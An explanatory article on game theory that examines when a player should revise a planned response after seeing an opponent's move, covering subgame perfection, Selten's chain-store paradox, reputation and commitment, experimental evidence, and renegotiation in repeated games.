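# Whether to revise a second-stage plan after seeing the opponent's first move

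## Plans, observed moves, and when a good plan needs no revision

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people's choices jointly determine what each of them gets. In many of these situations, one player moves, and another sees the move and answers it. The second player can choose his answer to every possible move in advance, or he can wait and choose after seeing the move. Threats and promises raise the question of whether these two ways of choosing are equivalent, because a person who makes a threat or promise says in advance what he will do after someone else acts.

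The question belongs to non-cooperative game theory, which Bonanno (2015) defines as the study of players who cannot sign binding contracts, whether or not they can talk to each other. Unless the rules of the game let a player commit to his plan in advance, he will carry it out only if he still wants to when the time comes to act.

### A two-stage example

In one example of a two-stage game, the first mover picks L or R in stage one. In stage two, the second mover sees that pick and chooses A or B, and the game ends. Theorists draw this game as a tree. Each node is a point where a player must choose, each branch from a node is an action, and each endpoint gives every player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome.

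Sometimes a player has to move without knowing where in the tree he is, perhaps because he saw only part of what the first mover did. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses the field's standard term, information set, for a set of nodes that a player cannot tell apart given what he has observed. In this example the second mover sees everything, so he has two information sets, one after L and one after R, each with a single node.

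Suppose he expects L with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.3, and that his payoffs are these:

| First mover's pick | He plays A | He plays B |
|---|---|---|
| L (probability 0.7) | 4 | 1 |
| R (probability 0.3) | 0 | 3 |

A plan, which the literature calls a strategy, is a complete list, fixed before play, of what a player will do in every situation that could arise. *Sequential Games*, part of a textbook from Bocconi University in Milan, compares making a plan to writing a computer program, or instructing a trustworthy agent, to play for the player. With two situations and two actions in each, there are four possible plans. The value of each plan is its expected payoff, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

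| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| A after L, B after R | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7 |
| Always A | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 |
| Always B | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 |
| B after L, A after R | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

A plan can specify a different response to each first move, so a player whose plan is "A after L, B after R" is following it when he plays B on seeing R. This plan is worth 3.7, while the better of "always A" and "always B" is worth 2.8. The extra 0.9 comes from using the observation, and he can get all of it without further deliberation in stage two. If he could not see the first move, his two nodes would merge into one information set, leaving him only "always A" and "always B" and no observation to make him reconsider.

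### Equilibrium, and plans for moves that never happen

So far we have treated the first mover's choice as random, with fixed probabilities. Usually she has her own goals and expectations about what the second mover will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses a small game called Follow the Leader to show what this definition lets through. Smith picks a disk size, Large or Small. Jones sees the pick and chooses his own size. Both earn more if the sizes match, and most if both are Large. Jones's plan needs two entries, his answer to Large and his answer to Small, and the game has three Nash equilibria:

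- Smith picks Large; Jones answers Large with Large and Small with Small.
- Smith picks Large; Jones answers Large to everything.
- Smith picks Small; Jones answers Small to everything.

In the last of these, Smith picks Small because he expects Jones to pick Small whatever he does. Jones loses nothing by planning to answer Large with Small, since Smith never picks Large, so neither gains by changing his plan alone. Yet if Smith did pick Large, Jones would do better to answer Large, and a Smith who realised this would pick Large. Rasmusen thinks the theory should require Jones to re-optimise, meaning to choose again after seeing Smith's move. Under this requirement, called sequential rationality, each choice must be the player's best when he makes it, given his beliefs at that time.

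Backward induction applies the requirement by solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming a best choice at each step. Jones's best reply is to match Smith's choice, whether Large or Small, so Smith, looking ahead, picks Large, and only the first equilibrium on the list remains. A stricter definition of equilibrium also applies the requirement. A subgame is a part of a game that starts at a point known to all players and can be analysed as a game by itself. Plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965 and gave it that name ten years later in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He also pointed out that a table of plans and payoffs is not enough to tell whether an equilibrium is subgame-perfect, because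 it leaves out the order of moves.

A subgame cannot begin in the middle of an information set, so subgame perfection places few restrictions on plans when players only partly observe each other's moves. In such games a player needs a belief, meaning a probability for each node in his current information set. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) define an equilibrium that specifies beliefs at every information set, including those off the path, which play does not reach when everyone follows the equilibrium plans. Given these beliefs, every decision must be part of a best plan for the rest of the game.

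### Why a best plan stays best

A careful player does not need to re-optimise at every turn while play stays on the path, and a few lines of algebra show why.

Write o for something the second mover may observe, P(o) for its probability, and s(o) for the action that plan s lists against it. Write U(a, o) for his expected payoff from action a once he has seen o. The value of the plan is then a sum with one term for each possible observation:

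V(s) = Σ P(o) × U(s(o), o)

The action planned for an observation affects only that observation's term in the plan's expected payoff. So if s is the best plan beforehand, no action can do better than s(o) after an observation o that has positive probability. If another action had an expected payoff higher by d, a plan that used it at o and matched s everywhere else would be worth P(o) × d more than s. A player who re-optimises after seeing o will therefore choose the planned action or one exactly as good.

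In the example, a player who had settled on "always A" would gain 3 by switching to B after R. Since R has probability 0.3, his original plan fell short of the best one by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Wanting to revise a plan after a possible observation is a sign that the plan was not the best one available.

*Sequential Games* proves the same theorem for longer games, in which a player may move several times. The proof again keeps the old plan everywhere except after the observation in question, substitutes the supposed improvement there, and compares the result with the old plan. It follows that a player who has found his plan best at the start needs to check it again only at points he had thought impossible.

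The result carries over to equilibria with hidden moves. Slantchev (2008), in the lecture notes *Game Theory*, states it for any information set that equilibrium play reaches with positive probability, and checks it on a card game due to Roger Myerson. A card is red or black with equal chance. Player 1 sees it and then raises or folds. After a raise, player 2, who has not seen the card, either passes and loses 1, or meets the bet and wins 2 if the card is black but loses 2 if it is red. In equilibrium, player 1 always raises on red and raises on black with probability 1/3, while player 2 meets a raise with probability 2/3.

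After a raise, player 2 can work out her belief by Bayes' rule, dividing the probability of reaching a particular node by the probability of reaching the information set. A raise on black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and a raise on red has probability 1/2, so her belief that the card is black is (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. Meeting then pays 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as passing, so she has no reason to abandon her planned mixture of the two. Her probability for black has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, but her plan does not change, because it was a plan for responding to a raise and already allowed for what she would learn from one.

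The algebra assumes that the player's tastes and memory are stable. Stable tastes mean that U is the same function when he acts as when he planned, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who resolves at noon to skip dessert and wants it badly at eight. On memory, *Sequential Games* compares a friendly game of chess, where the players have to remember the moves, with a tournament, where a written record keeps them available.

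Finally, he must judge plans by their average payoff. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives a case where he does not. Player 1 can play L, R or O. O ends the game and pays player 2 −1. After L or R, player 2 must choose M or N without knowing which one player 1 played. M pays him 101 after R and 0 after L; N pays him 100 after R and 101 after L. Player 2 gives R a probability of at least, say, 98 per cent, does not know how to divide the remaining 2 per cent, and judges each choice by the least favourable division. Before play, the least favourable division always puts the 2 per cent on O, and against that M is better. Once it is his turn, he knows that player 1 did not play O, so the worst case for M puts the 2 per cent on L. M now guarantees him only 98.98 on average and N guarantees 100, so he switches almost entirely to N, keeping M with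 probability 1/102.

He revises even though every belief he held gave his information set a positive probability. The worst case depends on the whole range of outcomes, so the value of a plan no longer splits into one term per observation. For players like this, Aryal and Stauber recommend consistent planning, which goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. The player forecasts his own later choices and plans around them.

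### Where the derivation stops working

If a player averages payoffs in the ordinary way, a good plan can need revision only because of some feature of the game. The formula requires that P(o) be positive, that P(o) not change when the plan changes, and that U(a, o) be a definite number.

To see why the first requirement matters, suppose the second mover is certain of L. The payoff after R then has zero weight, so "always A" and "A after L, B after R" are both worth 4. But if R happens, A yields 0 and B yields 3, so a player who had planned "always A" gains 3 by revising. Jones's plan to answer Small to everything passed as optimal for the same reason, as does the threat to fight a market entrant, which doesn't lower the threatening firm's payoff as long as nobody enters.

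Bayes' rule also can't supply beliefs after a move that had probability zero, because it would require dividing by zero. Slantchev gives two examples in which player 1 holds a wrapped book, either a game theory reference or a Star Trek manual, and can offer it to player 2 or keep it. Let q be the probability player 2 assigns to the game theory book when she sees an offer. In the first example, accepting pays her q and refusing pays q − 1. In one Nash equilibrium, she refuses all gifts and player 1 never offers one, but if he offers one anyway, she should accept, whatever q is. In the second example, accepting pays 2q − 1 and refusing pays 0. She should accept only if q is above one half, but if she had thought an offer impossible, the equilibrium plans don't determine q. Slantchev's basic definition then permits any value. He finds this unsatisfying and says that much research has gone into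 deciding which beliefs are reasonable.

Kreps and Wilson's answer restricts beliefs off the equilibrium path. As Kreps and Ramey (1987) describe the construction in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, one takes plans that give every action positive probability, computes beliefs from them, and lets the plans approach the equilibrium. The small probabilities are often read as trembles, or slips of the hand. *Sequential Games* requires less. A surprised player forms a new belief and updates it in the ordinary way until something happens that the new belief had also ruled out.

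The second requirement is that the probabilities do not depend on the plan, since the derivation changed the plan's action after o while holding P(o) fixed. This holds in a Nash equilibrium by definition, because each player takes the other's plan as fixed. It fails if the first mover can learn or predict the second mover's plan and adjusts to it. If, in the example, she still plays L with probability 0.7 against "A after L, B after R" but with probability 0.95 against "always A", then "always A" is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. That beats 3.7, so "always A" is the best plan beforehand. R still happens one time in twenty, and he would then get 3 from B but 0 from A. Switching to B makes him better off at that moment. But if the first mover foresees the switch, she is in effect facing "A after L, B after R", so she returns to playing L with probability 0.7 and his average falls by 0.1.

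Kydland and Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), found this structure in economic policy. A government that always picks the best decision for the current situation can fail to maximise its own objective, even when everyone agrees on the objective and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. They argue that this happens because the government is playing against rational people, who form expectations about its policy, rather than against nature.

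A player in this position can keep to the better plan only if he has a commitment, meaning an act or disposition that fixes his later choice even if he would then prefer another. Rasmusen advises modellers to include any such device in the game as an explicit earlier move, "commit to do X", and then apply sequential rationality as usual. Accepting equilibria that are not subgame-perfect would instead let every player commit to anything.

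The last requirement, a definite U(a, o), can fail when both players act in stage two. Suppose that in the example they choose between A and B simultaneously after R. Both get 3 if both play B, 1 if both play A, and 0 if they differ, so both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria of that subgame. The second mover planned to play B after R because he expected her to play B too. If seeing R persuades him that she will play A, then B is worth 0 to him and A is worth 1, so he should revise, even though R had probability 0.3 all along and his plan did not influence it.

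The theorem still holds for any fixed forecast of what she will do in stage two, but the rules and payoffs do not determine that forecast. Subgame perfection allows either equilibrium, so backward induction has two values to carry back to stage one when it needs one. According to *Sequential Games*, this problem does not arise in finite games where only one player moves at each stage and no player gets the same payoff from two different endings, because such a game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

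## The threat to fight a market entrant

Selten built a small game around the kind of threat that costs nothing as long as nobody tests it. A shop has a town to itself, and its owner, the incumbent, would like to keep it that way. A rival, the entrant, decides whether to open a shop there or put her money elsewhere. If she enters, the incumbent can accommodate her, which means sharing the market at normal prices, or fight her with a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives Selten's payoffs:

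| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 1 | 5 |
| She enters, he accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| She enters, he fights | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the incumbent plans to fight entry and the entrant stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because entering would bring her 0 instead of 1, and he collects 5 whatever he planned to do if she entered. If he would fight with probability f, entering is worth 2(1 − f) to her, so any plan to fight at least half the time keeps her out. There is also an equilibrium in which she enters and he accommodates.

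If she enters despite the threat, the incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, so he accommodates. His decision after entry is a subgame whose only equilibrium is accommodation, so the plan to fight is not part of any subgame-perfect equilibrium. An entrant who works this out will enter, since she gets 2 by entering and 1 by staying out.

Even before the entrant moves, the incumbent's plan to fight is as good as the plan to accommodate only if entry is impossible. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability ε, the plan to fight is worth 2ε less, because fighting gives the incumbent a payoff 2 lower than accommodating.

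This is one of the plainest cases for revision in game theory. The threat was meant to keep her out. Once her shop is open, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would cost 2 without closing the shop. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) criticises most earlier models with a single entrant on these grounds, because the incumbent would not be willing to fight if the entrant called the bluff. According to Kamiński (2017), the economist Thomas Schelling's notion of an "incredible threat" was intuitive but hard to formalise, and Selten's subgame perfection later formalised it and also removed unreasonable equilibria that have nothing to do with threats.

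Still, the incumbent would get 5 if the entrant were sure that he could not revise his plan, but he gets 2 because she knows he can. Her knowledge therefore lowers his payoff by 3, although being able to revise the plan raises his payoff by 2 once she has entered.

### Changing the payoffs in advance

The incumbent can get those 3 units back by changing his payoffs before she moves. Suppose he deposits a bond of 3 with a third party, who will keep it if he accommodates an entrant and return it otherwise. Accommodating now pays him 2 − 3 = −1, while fighting still pays 0, so he will fight if she enters. She sees this and stays out, he collects 5, and the third party returns the bond. Any bond above 2 would work.

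The bond hurts the incumbent if the entrant comes in anyway. Suppose that with probability e she has a reason, unknown to him, to enter whatever he does. With the bond he gets 5(1 − e) on average, because he gets 5 if she stays out and 0 if she enters and he fights. Without it she enters for certain and he gets 2. The bond is therefore worth posting only when e is below 0.6.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that a person can strengthen his position by giving up some of his options. Slantchev's lecture *Credible Commitments* discusses Schelling's example of the American troops in Western Europe during the Cold War. The United States could not calmly have accepted the deaths of tens of thousands of its citizens, so a Soviet attack would have drawn it into the war even if it cared little for Europe. Like the bond, the troops made the soft response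 more painful than the hard one. Slantchev compares this threat with a promise, such as economic aid for every year without an attack. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, but the United States would have had to pay the aid for each year of peace, and the payments could have strengthened the enemy.

A business can make its threat to fight an entrant more credible by building a factory. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit considers an incumbent that installs production capacity before the entrant decides whether to enter. Once the incumbent has paid for the machines, extra output costs it only labour and materials, so it will choose to produce more after entry than a firm that still had to buy them. This extra output lowers prices and reduces the entrant's profit.

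With Selten's numbers, suppose an extra plant costs 1 and helps only in a price war, where it improves the incumbent's result by 3.

| What happens | Incumbent with no commitment | With a bond of 3 | With the extra plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| She enters, he accommodates | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| She enters, he fights | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the plant, he gets 2 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so she stays out and he gets 4. That is less than the 5 he gets with the bond, because he pays for the plant whether or not she enters, but it is twice what he would get without a commitment. The cost of the plant has to be sunk, meaning that he can't recover it. If he could sell the plant after entry for the full price of 1, he would get 2 from either fighting or accommodating, and she could no longer count on a price war.

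In either case the incumbent doesn't need the willpower to carry out a plan he dislikes. He re-optimises after entry, and fighting is his best choice because he arranged the payoffs that way. But he has to commit before the entrant does. If she signs an unbreakable lease before he posts his bond, entry is certain, and the bond would only cut his payoff from 2 to 0. She also has to see the commitment clearly, because it may lose its effect if she observes it with errors. A disposition to fight can serve as a commitment too, if entrants can recognise it.

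### Twenty towns

An incumbent with many shops also seems able to make the threat credible by fighting an early entrant at a loss to frighten off the rest. *The chain store paradox* (Selten 1974) models this idea with a chain store that has branches in twenty towns, each with one potential entrant. The entrants decide one after another, everyone sees all earlier moves, and the payoffs in each town are those of the single-town game. The owner wants to maximise his total payoff over all twenty towns.

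Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, illustrates why fighting looks sensible. Suppose the owner fights the first seven entrants, earning nothing in those towns, and this keeps the next nine out. He earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those nine towns. Even before counting the last four towns, this is more than the 20 × 2 = 40 he would have earned by accommodating entrants in all twenty.

Backward induction gives a different answer. In town twenty the owner has no later entrants to deter, so the owner will accommodate and the entrant will enter, whatever happened in the first nineteen towns. In town nineteen, fighting would therefore lower the owner's payoff by 2 without affecting town twenty, so the owner accommodates and the entrant enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every entrant enters, the owner always accommodates,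 and the owner's total payoff is 40.

Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, points out that "always fight" and "never enter" still form a Nash equilibrium of the long game, as in a single town, because the owner never has to fight if nobody enters. The induction needs a last town to start from, so it doesn't apply to a chain without one. Milgrom and Roberts find a credible threat easy to construct when the supply of potential entrants is endless, but they also find numerous other equilibria, so the endless game doesn't predict much.

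The induction has an uncomfortable implication for an entrant who sees something unexpected. If the owner has fought in each of the first ten towns, the eleventh entrant should, according to the argument, still expect him to accommodate her, even though this model of him has failed ten times in a row. As Milgrom and Roberts put it, repeated observations of behaviour she never expected "do not shake its absolute confidence in its predictions".

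Selten accepts the induction argument but doubts that people would act on it or should be expected to. *The Chain Store Paradox* describes a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning, and warns readers not to treat the story as a model of a real market. Selten attributes the disagreement to limited human rationality. He proposes that people make decisions on three levels: routine, which relies on past experience; imagination, which involves picturing how events might unfold; and reasoning, the only level game theory allows for. Because people also choose among the levels' answers by routine, they can accept the induction as valid and still fight.

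In reply, Rosenthal kept backward induction but dropped the certainty about later moves. He thinks a player should treat other people's later moves as chance events and assign his own probabilities to them. An entrant in town twenty who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a fight expects 1.8 from entering, so her gain over staying out is 0.8 instead of 1. Rosenthal argues that such doubts can compound as one works back through the towns until most of the early entrants stay out, provided that people make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it.

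He doesn't give the details for the chain store, and the argument has a gap. If the chance of a fight in town twenty depends only on the payoffs there, it is the same whether the owner fights or accommodates in town nineteen. The owner then still loses exactly 2 by fighting in town nineteen. A fight can benefit him only if it changes what later entrants believe.

### A one-in-five doubt

Hidden information supplies this link. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps Selten's game but makes the entrants slightly unsure of the owner's payoffs. The owner knows whether he is the ordinary kind, who prefers accommodating to fighting, or the tough kind, who prefers to fight, but the entrants don't.

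Suppose there are only two towns, the owner is tough with probability 0.2, and a tough owner always fights. The analysis starts in town two, where an ordinary owner accommodates because there is no later entrant to deter. If the second entrant believes the owner is tough with probability p, entering is worth 2(1 − p) to her. She enters if p is below one half, stays out if it is above, and is indifferent at exactly one half.

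If the entrant in town one has come in, an ordinary owner can neither always fight nor never fight in equilibrium. If he always fought, the second entrant would learn nothing from a fight, her belief would stay at 0.2, and she would enter, so he would have given up 2 for no benefit. If he never fought, she would take a fight as proof that the owner was tough and stay out, so an ordinary owner could fight once and collect 0 + 5 = 5 instead of 2 + 2 = 4.

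He must therefore fight some of the time, with a probability x, and he will only randomise if fighting and accommodating are equally good for him. That requires the second entrant to randomise as well, so a fight must raise her belief to exactly one half. By Bayes' rule, her belief after a fight is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8x)

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives 0.8x = 0.2, so x = 0.25.

The owner's indifference determines how often she stays out. If he accommodates in town one, he reveals that he is ordinary, the second entrant comes in, and his total is 4. If he fights, he gets 0 in town one, then 5 if she stays out and 2 if she enters. Write y for the probability that she stays out after a fight:

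5y + 2(1 − y) = 4

This gives y = 2/3. The first entrant can calculate that she will face a fight with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Her expected payoff from entering is therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she enters.

In this game the observed move should change what the observer does. A second entrant who planned to enter because her belief was only 0.2 no longer has a reason to prefer entering after she sees a fight, which raises her belief to 0.5. A complete plan would already have allowed for this. In Selten's original game, her plan would list the same action after every history, because she could learn nothing from any of them.

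After a fight, the second entrant is exactly indifferent between entering and staying out, but the equilibrium requires her to stay out some of the time. If entrants always came in after a fight, ordinary owners would stop fighting. Only tough owners would then fight, so entering against one who had fought would be a mistake.

With only two towns, an ordinary owner gains nothing from the doubt, because he expects 4, the same as he would get if everyone knew his type. He gains when there are more towns. To deter the next entrant, the total probability of a fight must be at least one half. When the owner randomises, a fight raises the belief to the level that makes the following entrant indifferent, and by Bayes' rule the total probability of a fight equals the current belief divided by that level. The belief he needs to keep an entrant out therefore halves with each extra town, from 1/2 in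 the last town to 1/4 with two towns left, 1/8 with three and 1/1024 with ten.

If a third town is added before the two in the example, the doubt of 0.2 exceeds the required 1/8, so the entrant in the new town stays out. In Selten's twenty towns, a doubt of one in a thousand keeps out the first eleven entrants. An ordinary owner then expects a total of 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73, compared with 40 if there is no doubt. Kreps and Wilson point out that as the number of towns grows, the owner's average payoff per town approaches 5 if there is any doubt, however small, but stays at 2 if there is none.

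This makes Selten's result look fragile, and the result rests on a stronger assumption than it first appears to. The owner's payoffs must be common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that reputation can survive even when every entrant knows that the owner is ordinary, as long as the entrants aren't sure that the others know it. Each entrant then fears that the owner will fight her to deter the others.

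The owner must also care enough about later towns. Suppose he values a payoff in the next town at a fraction r of the same payoff now, one in the town after that at r², and so on. Fighting lowers his payoff by 2 today and raises it by at most 3 in each later town, so the later gains are worth at most 3r/(1 − r) to him now. This exceeds 2 only if r is above 0.4. Below that level, an ordinary owner accommodates the first entrant he meets.

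Beliefs after events a player thought impossible are a problem in this model, as they were with Slantchev's wrapped book. Kreps and Wilson give a two-town example with a probability of 2/3 that the owner is tough. In one equilibrium, both kinds of owner accommodate in town one. The second entrant stays out after an accommodation but would enter after a fight, because a fight, which she had thought impossible, would lower her probability that he is tough to 1/4. The formal definition allows this belief, but Kreps and Wilson reject it because a tough owner seems at least as likely as an ordinary one to fight unexpectedly. If a fight can never make an owner look less tough, the play described above is essentially the only equilibrium left.

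Milgrom and Roberts get similar results from a different kind of doubt. Their entrants suspect that the owner may be following a simple rule, always fighting or always sharing, instead of calculating. As this doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of a fight, but the probability that a fight would deter later entrants does not. Fear of price wars can therefore decide who enters a market where nobody ever sees one, which makes the theory hard to test on real industries. Milgrom and Roberts do mention some suggestive cases, including the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against new competitors and the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States.

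Trockel finds these models realistic but unsatisfying as an answer to Selten, because they change Selten's assumption that everybody knows everything. He tries to explain deterrence while keeping that assumption. In his version, the owner chooses between fighting and accommodating before the entrant decides, and she doesn't see his choice. Trockel argues that this is the same decision problem, since the owner's choice matters only if she enters. The entrant now has an information set with two nodes, so she needs a belief about what the owner chose, and she stays out if she believes he chose to fight. That outcome is sequentially rational, and in the long game past fights can lead the entrants to it.

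The problem is the claim that the two versions are the same. In Selten's game the owner decides after seeing her enter, when a fight is certain to cost him 2. In Trockel's he decides earlier, and if he is sure she will stay out, choosing to fight costs him nothing. Moving the decision forward gives him part of the commitment he lacked. The empty threat puts in doubt whether a choice made in advance is equivalent to one made on the spot, so the reordering can't settle the matter.

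### What players do in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had people play the chain-store game for money, with one monopolist facing a series of different entrants over eight periods. In any single period, weak monopolists earned more by accommodating an entrant, and strong ones earned more by fighting. Some sessions included strong monopolists, as Kreps and Wilson's model requires, and others did not. Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods in both kinds of session.

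Fights in games without strong monopolists are evidence against the pure induction argument, which predicts no fights, but it is not clear that they support the reputation model. The model could explain them if players came to the laboratory already suspecting that some monopolists enjoyed fighting whatever the payoffs. That is plausible, but the model is difficult to refute if one can assume whatever doubts it needs. Jung and colleagues rejected a number of the detailed predictions of Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium that they could test, and also found important departures from more general versions of the theory.

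James Sundali, working with Amnon Rapoport, got results closer to what Selten's induction predicts. His dissertation, *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, covers three experiments that differed in the size of the payoffs, the number of entrants, whether the chain store was anonymous, and whether people played both roles or only one. Across all three, entrants came in on 459 of 550 trials, or 83 per cent. Some chain stores tried to deter entry, but they mostly failed.

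Jung and colleagues' main finding, that people playing the monopolist try to build a reputation, is compatible with Sundali's finding that people playing entrants are often unimpressed. Selten's payoffs give a rough idea of what this means for the store. An owner who fights every entrant gets 5 from each town where the entrant stays out and nothing elsewhere, so more than two entrants in five must stay out for him to do better than the 2 per town he would get by accommodating them. In Sundali's experiments, about one in six stayed out. That average includes trials of stores that never tried to deter entrants, so it probably understates what a determined fighter could achieve.

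A high rate of entry doesn't by itself show that the entrants were reasoning backwards from the last town, because Kreps and Wilson's model also predicts entry when the series is short and the doubt is small, as in the two-town example. Sundali suggests that deterrence might succeed with more entrants or larger payoffs. In the reputation model, more entrants should help, because each additional town halves the doubt that the store needs. Larger payoffs should not help, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the equilibrium unchanged. If higher stakes did keep entrants out, something outside the model would have to explain it, such as how people feel about risking a large loss.

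## A punishment both players would rather cancel

The incumbent who threatens an entrant wants to drop his threat on his own once she enters. Other punishments are ones that neither player would drop alone, but that both would prefer to drop together. A small game played twice has such a punishment. Both players choose L, M or R at the same time, see the result, and then choose again from the same table. The row player's payoff comes first, and each player's total is the sum over the two rounds.

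| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the players played only once, both playing L or both playing R would be an equilibrium. Both playing M gives them more than either, but a player who expects the other to play M gets 5 by playing L.

Suppose both players plan to play M in round one, then R in round two if both played M, and L otherwise. A player who follows the plan gets 4 + 3 = 7, one who switches to L in round one gets 5 + 1 = 6, and one who switches to R in round one gets 0 + 1 = 1. Whatever happens in round one, the plan leads to an equilibrium of the table in round two. Slantchev proves that checking departures at one stage at a time is enough in games of this kind, so the plan is subgame perfect.

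A player who has just seen L faces the same second-round payoffs as one who has just seen M. After L is played in the first round, each player plays L in the second only because each expects the other to. Subgame perfection allows this because it requires only that neither player could gain by revising the plan alone.

The plan depends on the table having two equilibria. Without R, the table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best to play L whatever the other does, so both would play L in both rounds, by the same induction as in Selten's twenty towns. With R available, they can do even better in a longer game by playing M in every round except the last and R in the last, and switching to L for good if either departs from this. Over ten rounds, that averages 3.9 each. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game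 has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible combination that gives each player more than the others could hold him down to.

### Cancelling the punishment

Suppose one player cheats in round one by playing L against M, so she gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Under the plan, both should play L next and get 1 each, but they would get 3 each if both played R. If they can talk, either can propose R, and neither has a reason to break the agreement, since R is the best response to R. They revise the plan together, and she ends with 5 + 3 = 8.

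A player who expects the punishment to be cancelled will not play M in round one. With 3 assured in round two, playing L against M earns 8 in total, while playing M against M earns only 7. The best the pair can still do is play R in both rounds, for 6 each. Cancelling the punishment gives each player 2 more once someone has cheated, but expecting it to be cancelled leaves each with a total of 6 instead of 7.

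Ray (2006) and Farrell and Maskin (1989) discuss this problem in papers both titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Ray describes the same paradox in an almost identical game. The players choose the cooperative plan at the outset because they jointly prefer it, but after someone cheats, the same joint preference leads them to abandon it. Farrell and Maskin make this their objection to the usual practice of assuming that players pick a good equilibrium. If talking beforehand gets players to a good outcome, talking later should too, so Farrell and Maskin doubt any equilibrium that relies on a punishment that hurts both sides.

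The damage this does depends on how likely the players are to cancel the punishment. If they cancel with probability q, cheating is worth 5 + 3q + (1 − q) = 6 + 2q, which is less than 7 when q is below one half. *Relational Contracting, Repeated Negotiations, and Hold-Up* (Kranz, 2013) models long-term relationships in which new negotiations occur with some probability and disregard past behavior. The two traditional approaches, in which the original agreement always stands or never does, are the extreme cases.

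The players might not even have to speak, since each could work out alone that R is better for both. But switching is risky. A player gets 3 if both switch to R, 1 if both stay with L, and 0 if their choices differ, so he should switch only if he thinks the chance that the other will is above one quarter. A message proposing R makes switching much easier. It is believable because someone who secretly intends to play L wants the other to play L as well, and so gains nothing by proposing R. This makes a proposal to cancel the punishment more believable than a promise to play M in round one, since a player who intends to cheat also wants the other to play M.

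The argument so far treats the cheating as past and leaves out what it might reveal about the cheater's next move, which forward induction would use to judge the agreement.

### Making the punishment worth carrying out

The players would not agree to cancel the punishment if the one carrying it out preferred it to forgiveness. Suppose the table had two more actions, P and Q. If both play P, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 0.5. If both play Q, the row player gets 0.5 and the column player gets 4. Every other pair that includes P or Q gives both players 0. Then (P, P) and (Q, Q) are both equilibria.

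The players can now agree to play R in round two unless exactly one of them departed from M in round one. If exactly one did, they play whichever new equilibrium gives the cheater 0.5 and the victim 4. Cooperating still yields 7 in total, while cheating yields 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. If the cheater proposes switching to R, the victim refuses, because he would get 3 instead of 4.

Suppose she could offer him money, measured in the same units as the payoffs. He would need at least 1 to accept R, so she would end up with at most 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. She still would not gain by cheating, but she would no longer be sure to lose by it.

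### Definitions of renegotiation-proof play

Theorists call a plan renegotiation-proof if the players would never jointly want to leave it. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, they find such plans by working backwards. They start with the equilibria of the last round and discard any that is worse for both players than another. Then they find the equilibria of the last two rounds, allowing only the remaining equilibria in the last round, and discard some of these on the same grounds. They repeat this step back to the first round.

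In the original table only R survives in the last round. What the players do in the round before therefore can't affect what follows, so they play R there too, and in every earlier round. They average 3 however long the game is, although they could come close to 4 if they could not renegotiate. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that as the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs either shrink to a single point, as here, or approach part of the efficient frontier, where neither player can gain unless the other loses. According to Farrell and Maskin, the efficient case is the typical one.

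Ray uses the backward procedure to show that cooperation can break down at regular intervals. The following numbers fit his example. A lender charges 10 per cent interest, and a borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty of 110, so the largest safe loan in the last round is 100. The lender also decides which of two projects the borrower invests in. The better one earns the borrower an extra 22 on a loan of 100, and the lender earns the same from both. In the second-last round, the lender can therefore threaten to impose the worse project in the last round if the borrower defaults. This threat raises the safe loan to 120. The lender has no reason to cancel the punishment, because he loses nothing by carrying it out.

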